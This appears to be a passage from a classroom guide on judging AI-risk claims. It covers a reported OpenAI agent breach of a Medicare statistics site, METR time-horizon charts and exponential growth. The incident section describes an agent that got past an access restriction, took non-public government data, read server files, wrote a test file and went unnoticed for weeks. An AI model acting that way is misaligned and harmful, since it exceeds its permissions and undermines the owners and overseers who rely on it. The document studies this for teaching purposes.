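| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
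| 23 November | The government releases the documents |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age, it was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during training and evaluation.

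Students will find that their sources disagree. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which would make the delay a month shorter. OpenAI and the documents both give a June date, so July is almost certainly a mistake. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 18 June and counts 84 days until OpenAI told the government. The agent got in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in America. The blog counted from an American date to an Australian one, and the actual gap was 83 days. One day hardly matters, but the example shows students that two sources can give different dates without either being careless.

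The 83 days are better split into two delays. OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten the second. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

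### "No evidence" and "no"

The most important question for most Australians was whether the agent had seen anyone's medical records. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review "found no evidence" that the agent had. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, making a stronger claim: "No individual's medical data was accessed here."

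Students can rank these three statements by confidence and ask what would justify the strongest. The weight of "We found no evidence" depends on how thorough the search was. But Marles also said that the data were aggregated statistics, such as regional totals. If the site held nothing else, there were no personal records for the agent to find, and his wording was reasonable.

Marles was less careful when he said the system had not been "in any way compromised". According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had saved a small test file on the server. Marles may have meant that the site still worked, but many people would call a system compromised after that kind of access.

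### What did the agent want?

The agent had a research task and got past a restriction that blocked its access to some data. We can explain this without supposing that it wanted to harm Australia. It looks like the same kind of failure as the coin-seeking AI and the cleaning robot, but that is an inference. Students might suggest that training had rewarded the agent for finding data, or that its instructions didn't make the limits clear. A log of the agent's reasoning would help them choose between these explanations, though a model's account of why it did something isn't reliable.

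The breach also fell short of a full loss of control. The agent acted against people's wishes, but there is no sign that it resisted attempts to stop it, and for weeks nobody knew about the breach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares could reply that this is bad enough, because a company that misses a break-in for weeks might also miss something worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could point out that ordinary security would have kept the agent out and that staff confirmed the weakness within days of reading the email.

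Emily Bender would begin with OpenAI. In Gebru and Bender (2026), *「超知能」近づく？*, a Japanese edition of their article on AI hype, she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility for a company's decisions onto its product. OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards and gave it a way to reach real websites. A student who writes "the AI decided to hack Medicare" should also name the company that let it try.

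Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems were "potentially compromised", while Bot Mutiny says the model "reached" four systems in all. A system can be reached without being hacked, so students shouldn't write that the agent hacked four. In September the government set up a taskforce to find out whether the breach was illegal, so calling it a crime is still a guess.

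### Correcting two headlines

Students now write one headline that exaggerates the incident and one that belittles it, then swap with another group and correct them. These two are invented:

- "Rogue AI turns on Australia and raids patients' Medicare records"
- "AI glitch exposes health figures that were mostly public anyway"

In the first, "turns on Australia" gives the agent a motive that nobody has shown, and "patients' records" contradicts what both the company and the government say. A fair correction is "OpenAI agent broke into Medicare statistics site, but no sign it saw patient records".

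The second is harder to correct because it sounds calm. "Glitch" implies a malfunction, but the agent successfully entered a system it had no permission to use. "Mostly public" leaves out the non-public data. The headline also omits the delay, which Marles called utterly unacceptable, though he described the impact as relatively minor. A better version is "OpenAI agent took non-public government data, and the company waited weeks to report it".

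Both corrected headlines are accurate, but the second would worry a reader more. Students should notice that writing an accurate headline still involves choices about emphasis. The SBS headline is fairly good by comparison because it identifies the company and who disclosed the breach, but readers could take "Medicare" on its own to mean the whole insurance system rather than one statistics website.

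### Second lesson: how long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart that people often cite as evidence that AI is advancing fast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that many who share it suggest AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. The chart shows each model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced.

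METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, usually by paying people to do them. They then have an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model's horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

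METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the confusing term "time horizon". The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

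In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Lateral reading is useful here too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats another outlet's statement that recent models can finish tasks of "about a work week", but 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

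### Guess before you calculate

The teacher writes "1 hour, March 2025" and "27 hours, November 2026" on the board and asks the class to guess the figure for November 2027 if growth continues in the same way. A student who adds hours at a steady rate will say about 43 hours.

Psychologists call the underlying mistake exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by multiplying. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of rapidly rising numbers and asked them to continue it. Often two-thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct answer, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. But later studies found ways to reduce the bias. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated the spread of the coronavirus, but that prompting them to avoid the mistake made their estimates more accurate and increased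 their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that the bias shrank when people heard how long cases took to double instead of a percentage growth rate.

So the class should count doublings. Going from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 takes four, and 27 is most of the way to 32, which would be a fifth. The exact number is log₂ 27, or about 4.75. Twenty months divided by 4.75 gives one doubling every 4.2 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after another year it will be:

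27 × 2^(12/*d*) hours

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Same number of hours added each month | 43 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's first estimate for 2019–2025 | 89 hours |
| Doubles every 4.2 months, from the two end points | 196 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months, METR's newest estimate | 272 hours |

A gap of about 18 days in the doubling time makes a 76-hour difference after one year. After two years, the last two rows would be about 1,400 and 2,700 hours, or roughly eight and 16 months of full-time work.

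This exercise can also make students overconfident. Exponential growth bias is a mistake about what happens if growth continues, and students who correct it still don't know whether growth will continue. The number of new infections, for example, stops doubling when a virus runs out of people to infect.

Experts can do the arithmetic correctly and still misjudge the rate. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The 27 hours in November is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks. Students could write down a guess for METR's next update and score it if the update appears before the end of term.

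### Why two points aren't a trend

Calculating the 4.2 months is a good exercise, but the result is a poor estimate because METR used different tasks at each end of the comparison. Changing the tasks can change a model's measured horizon even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that this raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered that of an early version of GPT-4 by 35%.

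If the new tasks of November 2026 inflated horizons by the same 55%, the 27 hours would correspond to about 17 hours on the old tasks, and the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 4.2. The new tasks might equally have lowered horizons, which would make the real growth faster, and a class can't tell from two numbers which happened.

Trends from a single set of tasks are more reliable. If METR's researchers overestimated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

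Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The results for the longest tasks are also the least certain. In January only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November collection are estimates too.

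### From a long task to a catastrophe

The chart doesn't establish that people are in serious danger if AI can soon do a month's work alone. Someone in the class will make that claim, and it may turn out to be true, but students can list what else would have to be true for the danger to follow.

The ability would have to carry over from tasks with checkable answers to work that needs judgement. METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that Kapoor wasn't surprised. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. However, METR judged the best model's evaluation design "borderline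 above the bar", according to Faisal, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

The writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He found that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. One objection is that employees may have given the AI some impossible tasks, which would make the real-world horizons look shorter than they should.

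Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the opposite conclusion about where this leads. They forecast that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough at AI research for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers. They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is already making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If their forecast is right, AI will speed up its own development even more, and people will have less time to notice and fix problems. This is the strongest reason to take the chart seriously as evidence about catastrophe, but it depends heavily on models gaining the research judgement they still seem to lack.

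Longer tasks also matter for a more ordinary reason. If an agent does the equivalent of three days' work before anyone checks it, much of that work could rest on an early mistake.

But a time horizon measures only ability, not whether a system tends to work against people, what it can reach, or whether anyone could stop it. The Medicare breach was serious because an agent without the usual safeguards could reach a government website and nobody noticed. METR's chart couldn't have predicted any of that. Bender and Alex Hanna could add that the chart also leaves out harm from crude programs with a time horizon of zero, such as one that causes a family to lose its benefits.

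Students finish by correcting two more invented headlines. "AI will do a month's work alone by next Christmas" states an extrapolation as fact and omits the 50% success rate. "AI still fails half the time" is true for tasks at the horizon length, but it would have been just as true when the horizon was one minute, so it hides the progress since then. A fair version is "AI now completes some software tasks that take people three days, about half the time".

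### Questions for any claim about AI risk

The class used the same questions for a break-in and a chart, and they should work for whatever story students bring in next:

1. What exactly happened, or what exactly did somebody measure?
2. Who is the source, how do they know, and what do others say about them?
3. When did it happen, and when did people find out?
4. Which parts did someone observe, and which parts are inference?
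5. What is still unknown, and who could find out?
6. What else would have to be true for the larger conclusion to follow?
7. Which words in the headline are stronger or weaker than the evidence?
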